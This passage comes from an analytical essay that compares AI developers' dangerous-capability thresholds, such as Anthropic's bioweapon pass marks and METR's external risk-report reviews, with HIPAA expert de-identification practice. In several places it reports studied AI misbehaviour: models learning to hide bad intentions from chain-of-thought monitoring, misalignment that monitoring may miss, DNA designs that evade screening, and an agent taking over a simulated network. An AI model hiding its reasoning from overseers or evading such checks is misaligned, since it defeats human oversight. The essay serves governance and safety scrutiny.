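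| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% safe, above 80% dangerous | 83% and 72% | 80% | 80.2% and 87.2% |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Several screening methods evaded for one pathogen | Not reached | One method evaded for all ten pathogens, or every method for one | One method evaded for seven pathogens |

None of these marks was calculated from a limit on harm. The 22.1 per cent mark is the average score of the virologists whom SecureBio tested, and the 27-question mark is about 80 per cent of 33. The marks resemble the minimum cell sizes in disclosure control: someone chose a sensible-looking cut-off, and the test then gave a definite pass or fail.

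Claude Opus 4's test results conflicted. The model scored far below the threshold on the 33 questions and slightly below its predecessors, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. It beat the experts' average on the virology questions, but so did the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so that test could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. It scored above 80 per cent on one of the two long tasks and in the uncertain middle range on the other.

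Because of these results and the uplift trial, which came out just below its own limit, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its policy at the time allowed it to deploy a model that had passed the threshold only with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, so it applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The marks contributed to this costly decision, though no single one determined it.

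### The same tests fourteen months later

In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the marks "benchmarks of notable capability". Two of them have kept the same values, 22.1 per cent for the experts' average and 80 per cent for the upper mark on the long virology tasks. In 2025, a score above 80 per cent was supposed to indicate that a model needed stricter safeguards. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored above 80 per cent on both tasks and nearly three times the experts' average on the virology questions, but these results required no new safeguards.

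Anthropic did change its rule for the DNA test. In 2025, it considered a model close to the threshold if the model could evade at least one screening method and meet most of the criteria for a working design. Claude Opus 5 produced viable designs that evaded at least one method for seven of the ten pathogens, which would probably have counted as close under that rule. Under the 2026 rule, even the lower of two levels of concern requires success with all ten, so the model reached neither. Anthropic doubts that differences between models on this test reflect differences in what they could do in reality. That is a reason to give the test little weight, even when its result is reassuring.

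Anthropic ran no human uplift trials of Claude Opus 5 and held no sessions in which experts tried to misuse it. The company reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than its earlier model Mythos 5, so expensive tests were unlikely to change the assessment. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the lower weapons threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model had crossed it.

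One reason for the change is that the tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to distinguish between them. The clearest example is Anthropic's set of AI research tasks, which the company called "load-bearing" in 2025. In one task, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 73 times and Claude Opus 5 achieved 449 times, well above the 300 that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 5 also exceeded the top human mark on all but two tasks in the set. Anthropic still reports the scores but no longer relies on them, because a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if some models fail it.

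Instead of the test scores, Anthropic relies on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research is moving, only some of which it publishes. Staff experience covers far more than a fixed set of tasks could, but outsiders cannot rerun it as they can a published test. Anthropic (2026) had admitted in February that ruling out the AI research threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

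The other reason is that Anthropic already applies safeguards to models it treats as having crossed the lower threshold. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic argues that these safeguards make it "less consequential" to decide exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold. It describes the remaining risk of catastrophe as "low but still not negligible", which is no more exact than HIPAA's "very small".

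Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons, so that threshold still mattered. The automated tests alone did not settle whether the model had crossed it. On a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, Claude Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of 57 human specialists, though on average not better than the best of them. It also passed the mark on a test about the protein shells of harmless viruses. On several measures it equalled or slightly exceeded Mythos 5.

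Anthropic gave more weight to a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run. An early version of Claude Opus 5 had two runs. In one it gave up part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it spent hours checking its own methods and produced nothing. The experiment was closer to real research than the quizzes were, and it revealed a weakness they had missed. But it had only three runs, and a later version of Claude Opus 5 could overcome the weakness through better work habits, without any more knowledge of biology.

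### Whether the limit vanished when it began to bind

Critics can say that this limit disappeared as soon as models reached it. In 2025 a high score was a reason to add safeguards, and by 2026 it was only "notable". Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They point out that if a company does not publish its reasons for a change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. A stated tolerance for risk would help, because readers could see whether the company had changed its tests or the amount of risk it accepted.

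The changes to Anthropic's wider policy strengthen the criticism. The company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

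Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This avoids tying the company to a test that may be useless within a year, but it means that no score, however high, automatically triggers a particular action.

The reply is that the limit served its purpose. The pass marks were meant to show when a model might need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic added those safeguards in 2025, before it was sure they were necessary. It has committed to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. With the safeguards in place, the company does not need to keep testing whether they are required. By assuming that every comparable model is dangerous, it also avoids the temptation to explain away a high score.

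This is a good answer for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but a less good one for deciding whether they are strong enough, because that depends on how far the model is above the threshold. In the invented example with two attempts a year, a 0.1 per cent chance of success and a limit of 0.001 added disasters, the acceptable level of access falls as uplift rises.

| Uplift | Highest acceptable access |
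|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 11 | 5% |
| 51 | 1% |

Safeguards that stop 95 attackers in 100 would be just sufficient for a model with an uplift of 11 and far too weak for one with an uplift of 51. A developer that stops measuring uplift above the threshold cannot know which kind of model it has. Anthropic instead compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5, judged that Opus 5 posed no more biological or chemical risk, and gave it the same level of protection as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. If the assessment of Mythos 5 was wrong, this judgment could be wrong too.

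The pass marks were poor limits, and keeping them would have achieved little once every new model exceeded them. The bigger problem is that nothing equally definite replaced them. If a company assumes that its model is dangerous, it would make sense to set a numerical limit for the safeguards, such as the minimum number of hours a skilled attacker must need to defeat them. xAI's 1-in-20 rule was a crude limit of this type, but the company no longer has it.

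### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a limit on risk. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, set criteria for accepting it, and proceed with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. For the main risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, the criteria must be measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

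Under the Code, developers choose and justify their own tiers, and they may estimate probabilities in words. Expert determination under HIPAA is similar, in that regulators set a verbal standard and ask for a documented argument. xAI's 2026 framework closely follows the Code's steps, including estimating probability and severity, but does not state what probability xAI would accept. An expert in disclosure control is equally free in principle to choose a threshold, but other experts would ask for the reason if it fell outside the usual range of 0.04 to 0.33, whereas AI developers have no such range.

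Requiring a tier that the model has not reached also makes the highest tier very important. If a developer assumes that its models have passed the lower tier, as Anthropic does for weapons, the case for release depends partly on evidence that they remain below the next one. Anthropic revised that next tier in May 2026. The 2025 version referred to substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, while the current one refers to replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, but neither version has a number, so it is hard to know whether a given model would have been above the old tier and below the new one.

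California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI reproduces, covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

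New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and the same $1 billion threshold for damage. That version also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed the prohibition. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

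Developers have used similar figures. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and an earlier xAI figure of more than 100 deaths.

| Rule | How large the harm must be | How likely it may be |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
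| New York, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No "unreasonable risk" |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | "Acceptable", as the developer defines it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| Earlier xAI framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | No figure |

The numbers in the middle column specify how large a harm must be, but they set no maximum probability for it. A model with a one in ten chance of contributing to 51 deaths next year and a model with a one in ten million chance both involve the harm that California's law describes. The law distinguishes them only through the words "foreseeable" and "material". British transport regulators, by contrast, have a maximum yearly probability for an accident of a given size, so they can check whether an estimated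 risk exceeds it.

A figure for severity still helps a company choose which scenarios to analyse and avoid spending effort on minor harms. But a lower figure does not necessarily make a law stricter about any particular model. California's figure of 50 deaths covers more scenarios than New York's original 100 did, yet the first version of New York's law would have been more restrictive because it prohibited some releases.

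California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Unless the law also requires numerical limits, it gives companies a reason to leave them out, because a broken promise to keep risk acceptable will rarely be as clear as a broken numerical limit. For example, a company that promises its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions has broken that promise if a test shows the model answering 2 in 20.

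In a footnote to its voluntary policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence, and addresses the legal thresholds in SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A reader who wants to know what the company considers too dangerous therefore has to consult both documents, which use the term differently.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

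Pass marks apply to particular dangerous skills. Developers or regulators could instead limit a general measure of a model's ability, such as perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and, before each piece, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

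perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has three pieces and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a limit on capability would require a model's perplexity to stay above a set value.

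The measure has clear advantages over pass marks. It gives one number for any language model, developers can calculate it during training, and it does not need biologists to grade anything. It can also keep improving after a model answers every exam question correctly. Like a threshold of computing power, it would let regulators act before anyone knows exactly what a model can do.

However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. After training a model to predict text, developers improve it by other means, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or running a long research project while its predictions of ordinary text stay the same or get worse. Tools and extra computation at the time of use also add abilities that perplexity does not measure.

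The measure is also easy to game. A developer could, for example, change how its model divides text into pieces. If a model divides a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 4, it gives the whole passage a probability of 4^−100. A model that gives the passage the same probability but divides it into 50 pieces has a perplexity of 16, so it would look much less capable despite predicting the passage equally well. Regulators could prevent this by measuring per character and fixing the test passages. It would be harder to stop a developer from training a model to predict ordinary text slightly less well while leaving its useful skills intact.

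A company that had reached the minimum allowed perplexity could still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, so the limit would push research in that direction. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to slow progress, because capabilities would keep growing while perplexity stayed the same.

Perplexity is also less directly related to harm than the pass marks were. A virology test covers a skill that an attacker might need, whereas two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they know about viruses. Perplexity would also be the same whether a company kept the model behind strong filters or published its weights. A regulator could require adequate safeguards at each limit, but someone would still have to decide what is adequate, and they couldn't use the perplexity score to do so.

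## What an expert's signature adds to a number

A verbal limit such as "very small" or "low but still not negligible" has no effect until someone decides whether a particular release meets it. A numerical limit also requires someone's judgment, because the calculated risk rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Under the expert route in US health-privacy law, a qualified person decides whether the release meets the limit. In frontier AI, the company that built the model decides, and outsiders have only recently begun to check its reasoning.

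### Three jobs in one signature

The HIPAA expert chooses both the measure and the limit, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method*, a short legal reference from 2019. The person who decides whether a dataset passes therefore also sets the limit.

An expert also has to judge risks that the number leaves out. HHS gives the example of an expert who makes two files from the same patient records. One has detailed locations and ages in five-year bands, while the other has very coarse locations and ages in days. Each file may have a low calculated risk on its own, but anyone who could match the rows would have a detailed location and an exact age for every patient. The expert has to show that nobody can merge the files, if possible with a technical proof, or ask for further safeguards in a contract.

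The remaining job is to take responsibility. An organisation that uses expert determination instead of Safe Harbor may determine that its data no longer identify anyone only if a qualified person has determined that the risk is very small. If the analysis does not support that finding, the data may still count as protected patient records, and the organisation is responsible for having released them.

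Different people can grade a test, set its limit and decide how to respond to the result. In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, Deloitte graded the weapons plans, but Anthropic chose the limit of 2.8 and decided what to do about a result of 2.53.

### How an expert reaches a determination

HIPAA experts need no licence or certificate. If the Office for Civil Rights investigated a release, it would look at the expert's training and professional experience, including any in de-identifying health data. Any official check of these qualifications therefore comes after the data have been released.

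HHS based its guidance partly on what practitioners said at a two-day meeting in March 2010, described in HHS's *Workshop on the HIPAA Privacy Rule's De-Identification Standard*. The expert usually starts by assessing how easily the anticipated recipients could identify patients, then suggests ways to protect the data. The organisation's data managers decide which protections they can accept. The expert applies those and measures the risk again, and the cycle may repeat until both sides are satisfied.

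Experts therefore check their own work. Someone who has spent weeks generalising dates and postcodes also decides whether the result is safe, and is likely to overlook the same things twice. A second person who recounted the groups in the EdX file would have found that it was not 5-anonymous. The drug company in the eye-drop trial paid a separate firm to attack the report, but HIPAA does not require this.

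The regulator can ask to see the expert's written analysis and check who considered which risks. Nobody could check this for the Australian health department's release of claims data, because the department could not produce a documented decision to publish. But HIPAA does not require the organisation to publish the analysis, so patients whose records are in the file normally have to trust it without seeing it.

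Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates, based on how long they expect the protection to last. After that date, the organisation needs another expert review before it sends more data, such as the next month's records for the same recipient. The copies already released may still be safe, but if they aren't, expiry does not retrieve them. If a hospital sent monthly files for two years and then stopped, the recipient would still have all twenty-four.

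### Choosing and paying the expert

The organisation that wants to release the data usually chooses the expert and pays the fee. An expert who often refuses, or who insists on blurring the data until they are useless, may lose clients. The organisation can also ask another expert after a refusal. Suppose a file is borderline, and any qualified expert has an independent 30 per cent chance of approving it. An organisation willing to ask three experts has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7^3), even if all three are honest and competent. The rule requires documentation of the analysis that justifies the release, but that documentation need not mention the experts who refused.

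How much this matters depends on how often experts disagree. They could easily disagree, since one may use a limit of 0.05 and another 0.2, and they may count different populations. To measure their agreement, researchers would have to give several experts the same file and the same facts about the recipient, and have them work separately.

Even then, a simple percentage of agreement could mislead. If two experts review the same 100 files, each approves 90, and they reach the same verdict on 86, they seem to agree well. But two people who each approved 90 files at random would agree on about 82, so Cohen's kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The experts would both refuse only three files and disagree about fourteen, and the organisation could get any of those fourteen approved by choosing the expert who approves it.

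Enforcement could discourage this, but a regulator who sees the documents only on request does not routinely check for weak determinations. The Australian case does not show how a regulator would treat a weak determination, because no expert had certified that release. A regulator can easily act against a department with no documented decision, but would find it much harder to act against an organisation whose careful, signed analysis turned out to be wrong, especially when the law does not specify a number the expert should have used.

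### A standing board

Statistical agencies often have a committee decide whether data can be released. At the US Census Bureau, a Disclosure Review Board of the Bureau's own specialists reviews tables and files before publication. Academics who work with confidential census records in the Bureau's secure research centres must also get their results cleared, and their papers usually cite the board's approval number.

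A board avoids some of the problems of a hired expert. The team that wants to publish cannot choose a more lenient board. The board can apply the same limit to similar requests, and someone else can set that limit, as the Bureau's senior executives did when they chose epsilon for the 2020 census. The board also sees many releases about the same people, so it can check whether a new table would expose someone when combined with last year's. An expert hired by one of Alice's two hospitals could not have checked that hospital's file against the other's, which was not yet public.

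But board members work for an agency whose purpose is to publish statistics, and they may share its mistakes. For years the Bureau applied looser rules to tables than to individual records, until its own researchers rebuilt records from the tables. The government can also limit a board's power, and the 2026 order against statistical noise took away one of the Bureau's main methods of protection. The staff do have a strong personal reason to be careful, because they can be imprisoned for up to five years for wrongfully disclosing confidential census data.

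### Who decides inside an AI company

Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. These arrangements resemble a disclosure review board more than a HIPAA expert, except that the people who make the final decision also run a business that needs to release the model.

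Outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to put in its system cards and risk reports. They can test the released product, but usually not a version without safeguards or a model that only staff use. An outside reviewer with access to internal evidence can assess some of what other outsiders can't see or test.

Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and asked an internal team and the evaluation organisation METR to review the argument. The report excluded harm that depends mainly on people's own intentions, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. It therefore provides no evidence about uplift, but it shows how outside sign-off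 can work.

### What the pilot review could check

METR's staff received the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, and evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below an autonomy threshold. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability the tests were meant to detect.

One of the answers was wrong. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, so that its reasoning looks harmless even when it isn't. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

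The reviewers had less protection against deliberate deception. They asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time they finished. They also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. One interview that matched the company's answers is weak evidence against deception, though nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic wanted to mislead them.

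In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low. They listed nine minor and three significant disagreements, down from seventeen minor and six significant ones in an earlier draft, because Anthropic had addressed many of their points. A HIPAA expert and the data managers have a similar exchange. The exchange with Anthropic improved the report, but it also made the reviewers partly responsible for the argument they were judging, and readers could not see how weak the earlier version had been.

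The agreement was also on words rather than a precise probability, because Anthropic's staff did not think they understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one. Two reviewers could both sign even if one took "low" to mean one in a thousand and the other took it to mean one in a million.

The judgment was also short-lived. Anthropic collected most of its evidence by 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. By then it had newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it found were outside the report's scope. Anthropic set out the conditions under which the report would cover a later model, and Claude Opus 4.1 met them. For AI, such conditions are a better way to decide when an assessment expires than a fixed date, because a new model can suddenly make the assessment obsolete.

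### Agreement on the risk, disagreement about the evidence

METR's later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that AI might automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one and a list of the differences, so this time readers could see what the company had changed.

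The review of 20 October 2026 dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's August assessment that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

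The verdict alone shows that an independent reviewer agreed with the company. The reasons for it are much less reassuring, because one of them is the model's limited capability, and that reason gets weaker with every new model. A signature alone would have hidden this, which is a good argument for HIPAA's rule that the expert must document the analysis as well as the result.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low for the models that existed on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But a company's own rules take effect at the threshold, so an outsider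 who disputes the company's judgment about whether a model has crossed it is also disputing what the company has to do.

Part of the dispute was about a number close to its limit. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

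METR's own estimate, like the uplift ratio for Claude Opus 4, was too imprecise to show which side of the line Anthropic was on. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into an index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. Although the reviewers could not produce a better number, they could tell the public how uncertain the existing one was.

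### Redactions and conflicts of interest

Readers of the November work have to take much of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed only small passages, and METR thought the redactions reasonable.

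METR has gained more freedom to publish. In 2025, a non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR's staff understood this as a check for leaked secrets, not an approval of their conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. The misalignment review of October 2026 still came under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part, but Anthropic did neither. Under terms announced that month, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

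In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more financially independent than a typical HIPAA expert. It took no payment for its work on automated research, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

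Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally may not audit someone they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that under such rules METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

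The last objection is the most serious, and the new terms do not remove it. Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. An organisation whose work depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. The point about staff is also partly valid, since the automated-research assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year.

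The published reviews are some evidence against the charge of bias. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to write that a company had plausibly crossed its own threshold, or that its report was far from adequate. But METR agreed with Anthropic in each of these three reviews that the risk was low, and nobody has seen what would happen if it concluded that the risk was high. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also warns that its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was not designed to provide robust accountability, even though the companies had no right to approve the joint publication.

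### Who checks the weapons findings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's autumn reviews cover only the first two. METR did not check how much the models help someone making a weapon, though a reader who hears that it agreed "risk was low" could easily assume it had. The August report also lists the change to the threshold for novel weapons, which is the kind of decision an outside reviewer could usefully examine.

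Government testers in the United States and Britain have examined Claude models before release, and contractors run and grade Anthropic's trials. These outsiders supply measurements, but Anthropic decides what the measurements mean. The company now also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators. SecureBio has the expertise to review weapons findings, but it helped create some of the tests that developers rely on. If it also judged whether the results of those tests were reassuring, it would be checking its own work, as a HIPAA expert does.

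Without such a review, the public has only the company's word. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company has strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". The statement is fairly credible because the safeguards cost the company money. A statement that the trials had found nothing concerning would deserve much more checking, since the company would gain from it.

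### Safety cases and promised auditors

OpenAI has moved towards a more formal sign-off. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Models must undergo review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. With a pass mark, a model may proceed unless a test raises an alarm, whereas a safety case requires those who want to go ahead to explain why the model should proceed. The argument can also cover what no single test measures, such as the chance that safeguards fail. A safety case is the closest thing in AI to the analysis that a HIPAA expert must document, and it has the same weakness if the people who write it and the people who approve it want the same outcome.

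Outside auditors may soon be more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The commitment follows from a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before anyone has settled what adequate controls are.

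The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors have to judge. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and that the right people approved the result. That is useful, but a company could follow its procedure and still accept too much risk. If the limit is a number, an auditor can recalculate the company's figure and compare it with the limit. When the limit is a word such as "acceptable", the auditor has to either defer to the company's interpretation or set the limit by supplying a different one.

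The table compares the forms of sign-off for which the rules are clearest.

| | HIPAA expert | Census Bureau's board | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Relevant knowledge and experience; no licence | The Bureau's own specialists | No legal standard; Anthropic asks for expertise |
| Independence | Data holder usually chooses and pays | Employees of the Bureau | No payment, but Anthropic controls access |
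| Access | The full dataset | Confidential data and earlier releases | Internal tools, data and interviews |
| Documentation | For the regulator, on request | Mostly internal | Public, with redactions |
| Expiry | Optional | Each approval covers a particular release | Each review covers models up to a certain date |
| Penalty | Fines for the data holder | Prison or fines for wrongful disclosure | Fines if Anthropic breaks its own framework |

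The penalties differ most in how they treat an honest mistake. HIPAA allows fines, though smaller ones, even when an organisation did not know it was breaking the rule, which gives the organisation a reason to choose a careful expert over one who is merely agreeable. California's AI law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An AI company that sincerely underestimates the danger of its model may therefore have broken no rule. A wrong judgment would damage METR's reputation, but only if somebody discovered the mistake, and few people can look for one while most of the important evidence is secret.

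## Whether the comparison holds, premise by premise

The argument for putting a number on uplift has two premises. The first is that numerical limits and expert sign-off made a vague legal standard, a "very small" risk, workable in disclosure control. The second is that uplift resembles re-identification in the respects that made this possible. If both are true, numerical limits and expert sign-off should work for uplift too.

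The argument is a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have published it in full, but two papers draw part of the comparison. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the early failures of anonymisation to warn that someone might combine harmless-looking answers from a chatbot, much as outsiders combined harmless-looking facts to identify people. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) borrows working methods from health-data privacy. It sorts data about viruses into five tiers and would keep the two most dangerous tiers in secure computer systems, where approved researchers can analyse the data but take out only checked results.

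Bloomfield and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk, and their proposal shows how hard vague standards are to avoid. They criticise rules under which scientists judge whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", but they define their own tiers with the same phrase. They leave it to a proposed government board to turn the tiers into objective rules.

The claim that uplift resembles re-identification covers six conditions, and the answer is sometimes different for cyberattacks and for biological weapons.

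### A bad event that people can define and check

In disclosure control, the bad event is re-identification, and whoever holds the names can check a proposed match, even if the attacker cannot.

The event in an uplift test can be equally clear. Laboratory staff can tell whether a sample contains what a participant was supposed to make, and a computer can log whether an AI agent has taken over a practice network. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a standard that such events meet: a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

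But completing a test harms nobody. The event that matters is a successful attack that would have failed without the model, and nobody can directly observe whether an attack would have failed. Suppose a model triples attackers' chance of success and never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it. Two-thirds of its users' successful attacks then happened because of the model, but an investigator could not tell which ones.

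Re-identification is also only a proxy for harm, since a patient whose record is found may never suffer for it, but it is a much closer proxy than passing a capability test. An employer who finds Alice's record knows her diagnosis, whereas a novice who passes a laboratory task is still far from having a weapon. This condition therefore transfers only in part, because evaluators can check success in a test but not the model's contribution to a real attack.

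### A list of what the attacker has

In disclosure control, the list of facts an outsider might know is manageable partly because the law limits it. HIPAA counts only reasonably available information, and Cohen points out that the EU's data protection law considers only the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use.

Anterola and colleagues make a similar list for hacking, with five tiers of attackers, from unskilled criminals who attack in bulk to state operators. A regulator could do the same for people who might build a biological weapon, describing them by their training, money, time and equipment.

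Such a description is hard to write because it has to cover skill and persistence as well as facts, and because the model may change what people in each tier can do. If an unskilled criminal with a model can do what only a professional gang could do before, the old tiers no longer predict much. Anterola and colleagues do not solve this problem. They acknowledge several simplifications, including the assumption that an attacker's tier does not affect the chance of completing each phase of an attack.

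In disclosure control, lists of what outsiders know have been incomplete too. Cohen could criticise the EdX team for overlooking LinkedIn because the team had written down what it assumed outsiders knew. A regulator could also set the list itself, for example by requiring every weapons test to assume a biology graduate with $50,000 and six months to spare. Companies would then test against the same attacker, which would be an improvement. But the real attacker might have more money, and that mistake would do far more harm than exposing three students. AI developers can therefore adopt the practice of writing a list, but they can't be confident that it is complete.

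### A risk calculated from the object itself

An expert can calculate 1/k from the file alone, without recruiting anyone to attack it. The closest equivalent for AI is an automated test. In one such test, an AI agent attempts a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. According to results Anterola and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. None of the earlier models they list had ever finished.

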